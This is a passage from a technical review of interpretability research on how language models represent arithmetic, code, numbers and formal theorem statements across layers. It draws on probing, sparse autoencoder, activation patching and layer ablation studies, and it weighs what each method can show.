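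The lens shows what the model is about to write, not necessarily how it represents what it has read. After `8=5+`, the model must produce a vector that leads to `3`. That vector could be close to "three" even if the model represents the whole of `5+3` quite differently from "five plus three".

To test whether the models use the shared space, Wu and colleagues took vectors from English sentences such as "Eight equals to five plus", where the next word has to be "three". They subtracted the vector for "three" from the one for "two" and added the difference at the plus sign of equations such as `4=1+3`, at layer 25 of Llama-3 and layer 30 of Llama-2. When the difference was added at the best strengths, the models wrote the smaller number and then another term to balance the equation, as in `4=1+2+1`, in more than 90% of 846 cases.

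This is good evidence that a direction taken from English prose has the same effect in a numerical equation at those layers, but weaker evidence that the change affected the calculation. Once the model has written `4=1+2`, it can use the 2 like any other input, and it might be just as likely to add `+1` if a person had typed the 2. Both layers are also close to the output, where a direction for "two" may mainly make the token `2` more likely.

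### Shared concepts across programming languages

Code gave similar results. After a comma in a Python list, the representations in Llama-2's middle layers were closer to the word "and" than to the token that came next. Before an argument of a function, they were closer to the argument's name, such as "start", than to its value. Wu and colleagues added the difference between the vectors for "start" and "end" at the opening bracket of `range(` at layer 17. Llama-2 changed from the one-argument form of the call to `range(0, end)` in up to 67% of 159 cases.

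Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, point out that these tests covered only Python, one model and a few selected tokens. They had CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B translate programs between seven programming languages, in 42 directions. They used the logit lens to get the ten most likely tokens at each layer, then looked these up in an English dictionary and in keyword lists for 22 programming languages.

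English words and programming keywords both had little probability in the first half of the network. Both rose sharply from about layer 15 of 32 and overtook the correct next token, with English words higher than programming keywords, then declined as the correct token became the most likely. In one example, CodeLlama was translating a loop from Java into Rust, which writes a range of numbers with two dots. The intermediate layers predicted "interval", "range" and "until", none of which are keywords in either language.

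This supports the idea that models represent what a symbol means before they choose how to write it. But the counts are biased towards words over symbols, because the keyword lists mostly leave out numbers, punctuation and variable names. Many keywords, such as "for" and "if", are also English words. A language with a long list of keywords also has more chances to match, which may be why C++ and C# appeared so often.

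Kargaran and colleagues also compared 581 programs that exist in all seven languages. Two versions counted as aligned if they were more similar to each other than to any of the other programs. The share of aligned pairs rose through most of the network and reached about 0.9 on average just before the last layer, where the excess similarity for arithmetic had almost disappeared. However, the versions of a program usually share variable names and structure, so a model could match them from these similarities alone, whereas `5+3` and "five plus three" have no characters in common.

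The researchers also looked for neurons that were often active on one or two languages and rarely on the others. Most were in layers 0–4, with a smaller group in layers 18–22. Neurons specific to a single programming language were mainly in layers 29–31, where the model has to produce the correct syntax. In Llama 3.1, switching off a language's neurons usually harmed the model most on that language, but this effect was much less clear for C# and Java, which closely resemble other languages. In CodeLlama, the effect was clear only for English.

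### One number in several notations

Numbers are a simpler case, because `570` and `5.7 × 10^2` have exactly the same value. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained linear probes on seven models with 7–8 billion parameters. At the last token of each number, the probe had to predict the base-2 logarithm of its value. For 570 in either notation, the correct answer is

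$$\log_2 570=\log_2 5.7+2\log_2 10\approx 2.51+6.64=9.15$$

In Mistral-7B, a single probe trained on both notations had an R² above 0.998 and a median error of about 2.3% of the number's value. The error is more convincing than the R² because the numbers had two to nine digits. A probe that used only the number of digits would already reach an R² of about 0.99, assuming the numbers were spread evenly within each length. To get the error down to 2.3%, a probe also needs information about the leading digits.

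A probe trained on only one notation did much worse on the other. R² was 0.56 when the probe was trained on ordinary notation and tested on scientific notation, and 0.34 in the opposite direction. A probe trained on both notations can succeed even if the model represents them separately. Suppose a vector has two entries, and the model stores the size of ordinary numerals in the first and the size of scientific ones in the second, leaving the other entry at zero. A probe that adds the two entries reads both notations perfectly. A probe trained on ordinary numerals may learn to use only the first entry, in which case it gives the same answer for every number in scientific notation.

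The poor transfer doesn't prove that the notations are separate either. Yuchi and colleagues note that many different probes fit the training data equally well. If a model has both a shared direction for size and a direction specific to each notation, a probe trained on one notation could use either. The probes may also have come from different layers, because the researchers chose each probe's layer by its performance on its own notation. The best layers for scientific notation were near the top of the network. A probe from an earlier layer could fail on scientific notation because the model had not yet combined the leading digits with the exponent.

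In real scientific papers, the R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to about 19%. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers have many roles in papers and that models may represent them in different parts of the vector.

Models also had trouble using the shared information. When asked which of two numbers in different notations was larger, the seven models were right only 50–70% of the time, although linear classifiers on their activations scored 93–99%. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation. The prompt caused some of the errors, because it included one worked example and two of the models nearly always chose the number in the same position as the example's answer. Still, the gap shows that information can be readable in a late layer without reliably affecting the model's answer.

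Numbers in ordinary notation are much more consistent across layers and contexts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, studied whole numbers from 0 to 999 in six models. Their probe assumes that a model represents a number as a combination of waves. For each possible value *n*, it calculates a score

$$s(n)=\sum_j (W h)_j\,a_j\sin(\omega_j n+\varphi_j)$$

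and chooses the *n* with the highest. Training sets the matrix *W* and the height, frequency and phase of each wave. A wave that repeats every 10 numbers can help identify the last digit, for example, while slower waves narrow down the size.

A probe trained on one layer of a small Llama model also worked well on most other layers, except the first and last. In all six models, a probe trained on all layers but one was close to 100% accurate on the omitted layer when that layer was an intermediate one. In the crosscoder experiments, by contrast, some features drifted between layers. The researchers attribute the probes' consistency across layers mainly to the residual stream.

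Probes trained on numbers in prose also worked on numbers in artificial mathematical prompts, but probes trained on the prompts did poorly on prose. The model therefore has a common representation of 12 in an equation and a recipe, but a probe trained only on equations may not detect it. This could also explain the poor transfer from ordinary to scientific notation.

Štefánik and colleagues also trained separate probes on the words "one" to "ten", each time training on nine words and testing on the one left out. In most models, the probes identified between five and eight of the ten words. This suggests that number words have a wave-like structure too, but it doesn't show that "seven" and `7` share it. Showing that would require training a probe on digits and testing it on words.

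Their results also suggest that a number may be present at a layer even when the logit lens does not show it. They tried the tuned lens, a version with a trained correction for each layer, on numbers that span several tokens. It recovered the previous part of a number from the last token's vector at most about half the time, while the wave-based probe recovered it 99% of the time.

### Matching theorems between proof languages

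The most direct evidence on longer formulas comes from Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*. They used a collection of mathematical problems written in several proof languages: Lean 4, Isabelle, Metamath and HOL Light. The task was to find a Lean problem's counterpart among all the statements in another language. They removed names, comments and proofs so that only the mathematics could identify a problem.

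The study measures success by mean reciprocal rank, the average over all searches of 1 divided by the position of the correct answer. If three searches put it first, second and tenth, the result is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53.

The researchers ran each statement through Gemma-2-9B and read the residual stream at layer 20 of 42. They encoded every token with an SAE of 131,072 entries and averaged the results over the statement. Then they gave more weight to rare entries:

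$$w_i=\bar f_i\,\max\!\left(0,\ \ln\frac{N}{1+n_i}\right)$$

Here $\bar f_i$ is the average activation of entry *i*, *N* is the number of statements in the collection, and $n_i$ is the number of statements on which the entry is active. In a collection of 400, an entry active on all of them has a weight of 0. One active on 99 has a weight of ln 4, or 1.4, and one active on 3 has ln 100, or 4.6. The best match is the statement whose weighted entries have the highest cosine similarity with those of the query.

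| Method | Lean 4 to Isabelle | Lean 4 to Metamath | Lean 4 to HOL Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, no SAE | 0.912 | 0.210 | 0.539 |
| SAE entries, no weighting | 0.882 | 0.095 | 0.493 |
| Random dictionary, weighted | 0.865 | 0.146 | 0.349 |
| SAE entries, weighted | 0.961 | 0.661 | 0.898 |
| Text matching only | 0.825 | 0.615 | 0.741 |

Isabelle looks similar to Lean, so every method did well on it. On the other two languages, the SAE helped only after the researchers weighted its entries. Without weights, common entries can make a wrong statement score higher than the correct one. Suppose a Lean statement has activations of 8 and 6 on two common entries and 1 on a rare entry for rounding. The correct statement in Metamath has 6, 8 and 1 on the same entries. A wrong one has 8 and 6 on the common entries, 0 for rounding, and 1 on another rare entry. Without weights, the Lean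 statement's similarity is 97/101 to the correct statement and 100/101 to the wrong one. If the common entries have a weight of 0, the similarities become 1 and 0.

The random dictionary did worse than the plain residual stream on every task in the study, even though it had the same number of entries and the same weighting as the learned dictionary, and nearly the same average number of entries active per token. The improvement therefore depends on the learned directions and can't be explained by rarity alone. The control is imperfect because the random entries were much less evenly active across tokens.

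The common entries that obscure the matches seem to be specific to these languages. The score for Metamath was 0.190 when Yang and colleagues calculated rarity from general text, and 0.588 when they used 3,000 theorems from Metamath's own library. An entry that responds to Metamath's syntax is rare in general text but active on nearly every Metamath statement, so only the second method reduces its weight. This fits the idea that the vectors contain the form of a statement as well as its content.

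Spelling accounts for much of the success, however. Many problems contain unusual numbers or function names that stay the same in every language. In one problem about rounding, both versions contain `floor` and 3702. A method that compares only words and characters scored 0.615 on Metamath, so the SAE's advantage there is small and only just statistically significant. Its advantage over that method is larger on HOL Light.

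In correct matches from Lean to Metamath, entries labelled as notation made 55% of the five largest contributions, and entries labelled as concepts, such as "limits and trigonometric functions", made 39%. A language model sorted the labels, and some labels are clearly wrong. For example, the entry labelled "mathematical or programming notation", which dominates the unweighted matches, is active on 99% of tokens in a general collection of text.

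The researchers repeated the two harder searches with an SAE at each of ten layers, eight of which are shown here:

| Layer | Relative depth | HOL Light, no SAE | HOL Light, weighted SAE | Metamath, no SAE | Metamath, weighted SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.248 | 0.800 | 0.138 | 0.512 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.335 | 0.867 | 0.212 | 0.451 |
| 15 | 0.37 | 0.458 | 0.880 | 0.233 | 0.727 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.541 | 0.900 | 0.207 | 0.667 |
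| 25 | 0.61 | 0.439 | 0.882 | 0.179 | 0.623 |
| 30 | 0.73 | 0.214 | 0.739 | 0.123 | 0.693 |
| 35 | 0.85 | 0.225 | 0.716 | 0.100 | 0.594 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.173 | 0.464 | 0.077 | 0.301 |

Matching works best in the middle of the network and much worse near the output. The exact peak is uncertain, especially for Metamath. At layer 20, the Metamath score ranged from 0.625 to 0.720 depending only on how many SAE entries were active, so differences of that size between layers may not mean much. The drop at layer 40 is far larger. Both searches also did best at a middle layer in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 of 32, although the researchers tested only five of that model's layers.

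Features for individual names and numbers could produce the score of 0.800 at layer 5, which is surprisingly high for a representation of meaning but only slightly better than text matching. The further rise by layer 20 is better evidence that the model combines these features into something more abstract.

None of these searches involved English, so they show that several formal languages share features, but not that a formula shares them with its English wording. The benchmark has also been public for years, and the model may have seen some of the statements in training. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model trained for search, scored 0.972 on Metamath without an SAE, so vectors can suit this task without one. The low score of Gemma's residual stream therefore reflects how its vectors mix different kinds of information.

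### The same sentences in different scripts

Serbian offers a cleaner way to change form without changing meaning, because it uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets and a program can convert one into the other without loss. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used 300 sentences in both scripts, along with English and Russian translations and paraphrases. At the last token of each text, Karne recorded which SAE entries were active in each of Gemma-3-27B's 62 layers, then measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity.

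| Comparison | What changes | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic | script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | script, wording and language | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | everything, including meaning | 0.13 |

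If each text activates 15 entries, an overlap of 0.39 means the two texts share about 8, while unrelated sentences share 3 or 4. The overlap between the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase dropped in the first layer or two, rose to a peak of 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declined. The pattern for arithmetic and theorems is similar.

Changing the script of a sentence is a smaller change than putting a formula into words. The two Serbian versions match letter for letter, while "x squared plus one" differs in length from `x^2+1` and replaces its symbols with words. The comparison between English and Russian paraphrases is probably closer to the formula case, although both texts are prose.

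Karne then examined individual features whose labels describe a subject, such as "Olympic athletes". He selected features that were active on both the English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and checked how often they were inactive on the same sentence in Serbian. At layer 16, they were inactive on 20.8% of the sentences in Latin script and 21.3% of those in Cyrillic. At layer 53, these shares rose to 25.6% and 34.6%. For English paraphrases, the share fell from 14.8% to 7.3% over the same layers.

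Even features that respond to meaning can depend on form, and this dependence grows in later layers. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms a model saw most often in training, since Serbian is rare on the web and Cyrillic is its less common script online. Notation could have the same problem. A feature for squaring might respond reliably to `x^2` and "x squared" but miss rarer forms, such as Metamath's, and its label would not show this. A missing feature doesn't always mean the content is lost, because a more general feature may be active in its place.

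### Features for form and features for meaning

Some of these results suggest that models preserve the form of a text, and others that they abstract away from it. Both can be true because a vector can contain features for both form and meaning. The theorem experiment shows this most clearly, because the shared features were already present but became visible only when common entries had less weight.

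This also explains why different measures can disagree about the same layer. A list of the strongest features for `8-3` and "Eight minus three" will mostly contain features for form, as it did in GPT-2. Measures that subtract a baseline or give less weight to common features are better at detecting what the two share.

Features shared by a formula and its English wording are easiest to detect somewhere between the early-middle and middle layers. Features for form seem to become more important again towards the output, where the model has to write a digit or a word in a particular syntax. The programs that Kargaran and colleagues compared are the main exception, probably because their shared variable names keep them similar until almost the last layer.

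Much of what the texts share may be simpler than the meaning of a whole formula. Features for trigonometry or rounding identify what a theorem is about, and a feature for the number 3 identifies one of its parts. A feature for the meaning of x² + 1 would also have to distinguish it from (x + 1)², which has the same letters, numbers and operations. The closest test so far is the one that swapped names in logical formulas, and it shows that models can represent who did what to whom in a way that is partly shared between English and formal notation. Nobody seems to have tried the same with algebra, for example by checking whether "add one to x, then square the result" is closer to (x + 1)² than to x² + 1. The test would need wording this explicit, because a phrase like "the square of x plus one" could describe either formula.

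## Does the network process notation in the layers where its features appear?

A feature can be detectable at a layer where the model doesn't use it. Experiments that interfere with the model have located calculation fairly well. It starts just past the middle of Llama-3 8B and nearer the end of Qwen 2.5 7B. But a model also has to read notation, such as working out that the `2` in `x^2` is an exponent, and write it, such as closing a bracket it opened earlier. Few experiments isolate reading, and many features for LaTeX in late layers probably help with writing.

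### How ablation and patching test use

Because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers added, a probe can read information that no later layer uses. Ablation can test for use, but it misses features that have a backup elsewhere. It can also cause errors even when the network doesn't use the feature, because later layers receive input unlike any in training.

Activation patching, which Busigin and Pinter used to study split words, replaces an activation with one from another text. Researchers run the model on a "clean" and a "corrupted" prompt that differ in one respect. One might describe someone who has 5 apples and buys 3, and the other someone who has 5 and eats 3. The researchers copy the activation vector at one layer and position from the clean run into the corrupted run, let the remaining layers continue, and check whether the answer moves from 2 towards 8. If LD is the model's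 score for the clean answer minus its score for the corrupted one, the effect is

$$e=\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

With an LD of 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75.

A patch can also break the model and make both answers improbable, and it then means little which one is more probable. *Test, then Route* (2026) therefore counts a changed answer only if the two possible answers still have a combined probability of at least 0.30.

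The position of the patch matters as much as the layer. Most arithmetic experiments patch the last token before the answer. If a patch at layer 13 works, useful information has reached that token by layer 13. An earlier layer may have computed that information at another token, such as "buys" in a word problem, before attention moved it to the last token.

### Word problems with numbers and with letters

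Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, used patching to separate the choice of an operation from the calculation. They generated 3,600 short problems and examined the token just before the answer, mainly in Llama-3 8B. At layers 13 and 14, the vector at that token began to favour words and symbols for the correct operation, such as "add" and `+`. At layers 15 and 16, it began to favour the two numbers. Calculation began at layer 18, where the feed-forward block had its largest effect.

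To check this order, they patched from a problem that means 5 + 3 into one that means 11 − 7. If layers 13 and 14 contain only the operation, the model should add the second problem's numbers and get 18. The probability of 18 rose at layer 13 and peaked at layer 14. It then fell, while the probability of 8, the answer to the first problem, kept rising until about layer 18.

The operation also transferred when the first problem had letters instead of numbers, as when someone finds *x* seashells and the tide washes away *y*. Patching from such a problem into one solved by 5 + 3 made the answer 2 more likely and 8 less likely. The effect began at layer 13 and was strongest at layer 15, where the model's answer flipped. The effect was nearly the same when the two problems had unrelated stories.

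This is good evidence for a shared stage. The problem written with letters contains no numbers, so its vector can't contain the answer 2. The later layers must have taken subtraction from the patched vector and the 5 and 3 from the rest of the prompt. That works only if the model represents subtraction in both kinds of problem in a form that the same later layers can use. The vector also contained more than the next token, which was `x`.

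However, both problems were in English, so the experiment shows that numbers and letters share a stage but does not show that formulas and prose do. Llama-3 8B solved only 16.5% of the problems with two operations, so its results cover only single operations. The researchers ran the two-operation version only on Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B.

The models' errors also suggest that choosing an operation and calculating are separate. When four models wrote out intermediate steps, their accuracy rose by an average of 58.7 percentage points at evaluating expressions, but by only 6.7 at turning a problem with letters into an expression.

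In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) found a similar order in Llama-3.3-70B on longer problems. At the token before the answer, a probe's accuracy for names and objects in the story fell from 0.78 to about chance at layer 22. The numbers became readable at this token at layer 40, and accuracy for the final answer then rose to 0.93 by the last layer.

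In another test, they replaced the vectors of every token in a question with those from a version that needed one fewer operation. Before layer 22, the replacement had its full effect on the answer. At layer 36, only 21% of the effect remained, so most of the information used from the question had already reached the tokens after it. This comes close to measuring when the model finishes processing the question's text, but the question was written in words rather than notation.

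| Model | Operation chosen | Numbers arrive | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | layers 13–14 (relative depth 0.42–0.45) | 15–16 (0.48–0.52) | from 18 (0.58) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | by 36 (0.45) | 40 (0.50) | after 40 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18–20 (0.67–0.74) | not reported separately | from 22–23 (0.81–0.85) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 29–32 (0.62–0.68) | not reported separately | from 36 (0.77) |

The stages occur at nearly the same relative depths in the two Llama models but much later in Qwen. A notation feature at a relative depth of 0.6 would therefore come after the choice of operation in Llama but before it in Qwen.

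### The same sum in symbols, code and prose

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared sums written in symbols, in Python and as word problems. In Llama-3 8B, they ranked the feed-forward neurons from layer 16 upwards by their effect on the answer, separately for each format. The three rankings overlapped most in the top 50–100 neurons per layer and less in longer lists, so the most important neurons seem to depend least on the format.

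Naganna and colleagues then looked for arithmetic problems that the model solved in one format and got wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the formats share one circuit for arithmetic and that failures come from the circuit's activations.

The formats seem to share neurons that determine the answer. But the researchers started at layer 16 because probes could decode the answer from about there, so the copied activations may already contain it. In that case, the patch would supply a finished answer instead of repairing the calculation. The experiment also left attention and all earlier layers unchanged, so it can't show how the model reads each format.

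Word problems and code seem to need processing that plain sums don't. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) suppressed processing specific to the particular sum in the first layers, let information move between tokens in only a few middle layers, and left the remaining computation to the last token. Models still did well on many kinds of mental arithmetic. According to Naganna and colleagues, models restricted in this way fail on word problems and code.

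### Addition layer by layer

*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) gives a more detailed account of plain addition in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Yan trained linear probes on the last token's vector at each of the model's 32 layers, using prompts such as `Calculate: 45+23 = `.

| Proposed stage | What the test identifies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Formula structure | a + b, b + a or a + a, where a is larger than b | nearly 100% by layer 14, even for four-digit numbers |
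| Core calculation | whether a digit position produces a carry | rises from layer 14, nearly 100% by 19 |
| Core calculation | the sum, out of ten candidates | near chance up to layer 8, sharp rise around 16, nearly 100% from 19 |
| Digits of the result | each digit of a three-digit sum | high and stable after layer 28 |
| Output | first layer where the logit lens ranks the answer top | layers 23–31, most often 30 |

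The results for carries and sums fit the patching experiments, which place calculation at about layer 18. The stages before and after calculation are less convincing. Yan calls the first stage "formula structure", but all the prompts have the same structure. To tell a + b from b + a, the probe has to compare the sizes of two numbers, which has little to do with parsing a formula.

The late stage for digits may be due to the probes' training data. The probe for sums chose between candidates such as 500 to 509, which differ only in the last digit. It was nearly perfect from layer 19, so the last digit must have been readable there, long before layer 28. The digit probes had only about 800 training examples, compared with about 3,200 for each group of ten sums, so they may have learned less well.

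Yan acknowledges that all the study's tests are correlational. A probe can read the sum at layer 19, while the logit lens first ranks it top at layers 23–31. This gap could mean that the network calculates the sum before it prepares to write it. But the logit lens sometimes misses numbers that a suitable probe can read, so part of the gap may come from the method.

Earlier work suggested that a model computes a sum twice. In *States Hidden in Hidden States*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read running totals in chains such as `13+24+41=`. In Qwen-72B, probe accuracy peaked around layer 10 of 80, dropped to almost nothing and rose again later. When they told the model to ignore the formula and answer "apple", only the later rise weakened. They concluded that the early layers process arithmetic whatever the task, and that processing in later layers depends on the instructions.

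The newer studies support the later phase better than the early one. In Yan's experiment, sums were barely readable before layer 8, a relative depth of 0.26, while Qwen-72B's early peak is at 0.13. The probes may also have done the adding themselves. Suppose attention has gathered two numbers *a* and *b* in one vector without adding them. A linear probe can give each possible sum *s* the score

$$2s(a+b)-s^2=(a+b)^2-(a+b-s)^2$$

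which is highest when *s* = *a* + *b*. The early peak could therefore mean that the model has collected the numbers, which is closer to reading than to calculating. The same objection applies to Yan's sum probe, but there the patching results support a real calculation.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether Qwen-72B uses information held at a plus sign. They stopped the tokens after the first plus sign in a chain from attending to the first number, so information about that number could reach them only through the plus sign. The model still solved some of the sums. This shows that a plus sign can pass on a number, but not whether the model uses partial sums, because only one number comes before the first plus sign.

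### What happens when researchers remove a layer

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set the weights of every layer to zero, one layer at a time. They tested four versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, including base models and models further trained in reasoning. Removing the most important layers (15 and 18 in Llama, 23 in Qwen) lowered accuracy on mathematics by 60–80%. The largest drops on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, were 10–30%. The same layers were important in all versions of a model, so their importance seems to arise during the original training.

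These layers match the stages that Cheng and colleagues found by patching. In the closely related Llama-3 8B, numbers arrive at layers 15 and 16 and calculation begins at layer 18. In Qwen 2.5 7B, calculation begins at layers 22–23. The components match too. At Llama's layer 18, removing the feed-forward block did about as much damage as removing the whole layer, while removing attention did little damage. At layer 15, both components mattered.

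The errors also suggest that these layers are involved in calculation. Without layer 23, Qwen still wrote fluent English and set up a problem about reading speed correctly, but it calculated 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. The same layers were critical for GSM8K and for 500 problems from MATH, which uses far more LaTeX. This suggests that they do something both tests require, such as arithmetic, rather than mainly processing LaTeX.

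The contrast with factual recall is harder to interpret. A damaged model has more chances to fail in a long solution. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it will get about 35% of ten-step solutions right (0.9¹⁰), compared with 90% of one-step answers. The model may also have more backup mechanisms for recalling facts, since *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes factual retrieval as redundant.

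Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, showed that long solutions can't fully explain why accuracy drops when layers are removed. They gave models 200 short questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and scored only the first token of the answer. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama still caused large drops. When they removed a quarter of the layers in three models, average accuracy on these questions fell from 72.5% to 29%, and further training raised it only to 51.1%.

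They also found some separation between writing and calculating. Without layer 24, Mistral-7B kept generating text after a valid answer, but its scores showed no matching drop. But in Qwen, removing layer 23, the layer that matters most for its mathematics, sharply increased the number of unbalanced parentheses in code. That layer therefore also helps Qwen write correct syntax and is not specific to arithmetic.

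Removing layers provides almost no evidence about symbol features in early layers. Without layer 1 in Qwen, or the first two layers in Llama, the models couldn't produce coherent text, which would hide any effect specific to formulas.

The choice of test also affects which layers look important. *TELL-TALE* (2025) reports that removing layer 3 of a Llama model improved its score on GSM8K-Hard, while removing early layers reduced accuracy on commonsense questions to near zero. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026), two rankings of the eight most important layers for GSM8K share only three layers.

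### Parameters specific to mathematics

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, searched for individual weights that matter for mathematics. They scored each weight by its absolute size times the strength of its input,

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

and took the highest-scoring weights for GSM8K. They then discarded those that also scored highly on reading comprehension or general knowledge. In Llama 3.2 1B, this left 1.5–1.8% of all parameters. Setting these to zero destroyed the model's performance on GSM8K, but hurt other tasks about as much as removing the same number of random weights. Increasing selected weights by 1% or 10%, depending on the model, raised GSM8K scores by 4–17% across five models.

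Christ and colleagues found that the selected weights were spread roughly evenly over the layers, and infer that the ability to do mathematics is too. But their method favours this result because it starts with the top 15% of weights in each layer. If a model had two layers of 1,000 weights, and the 300 most important weights for mathematics were all in the second, the method would still start with 150 from each. Later filtering could make the numbers uneven, so the result shows only that a similar share of each layer's top weights passes the filter.

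An even spread would also be compatible with the critical layers in Llama and Qwen, since every layer could contribute to mathematics while only a few do work that the others can't replace. The method doesn't show what the weights contribute. Solving GSM8K involves reading the problem, calculating and writing out the steps, and damage to any of these could explain why the model could no longer produce a useful worked solution after the removal.

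### Late features and the next token

A feature that helps the model read a formula has to affect later tokens, since attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested which layers have such an effect in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer for all tokens up to a chosen point and measured the change at the tokens after that point. Skipping layers in the first half of the model changed the processing of later tokens considerably, while skipping those in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top.

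The second half of the network still mattered for predicting the next token. Under the logit lens, predictions increasingly resembled the final one from around the middle of the network onward. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers mostly refine the prediction for the current position.

In an arithmetic example with Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the vector of one token at a time with an average vector mattered until about the middle of the network and had little effect after that. This agrees with the patching experiments, in which the numbers reach the last token at layers 15 and 16. Calculation at layer 18 also fits, even though it falls in the second half, because the answer is the next token. For the same reason, experiments with one-token answers can't cleanly separate calculating the answer from writing it.

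The LaTeX entries at layers 28 and 29 of Llama-3.1-8B promote dollar signs and minus signs attached to brackets. They probably help the model choose its next symbol and do little for its understanding of the formula so far. This is inferred from measurements that come mostly from ten GSM8K problems and did not test LaTeX separately. A feature for the inside of a formula could help the model interpret the symbols that follow if it forms at layer 10, but layer 28 is probably too late.
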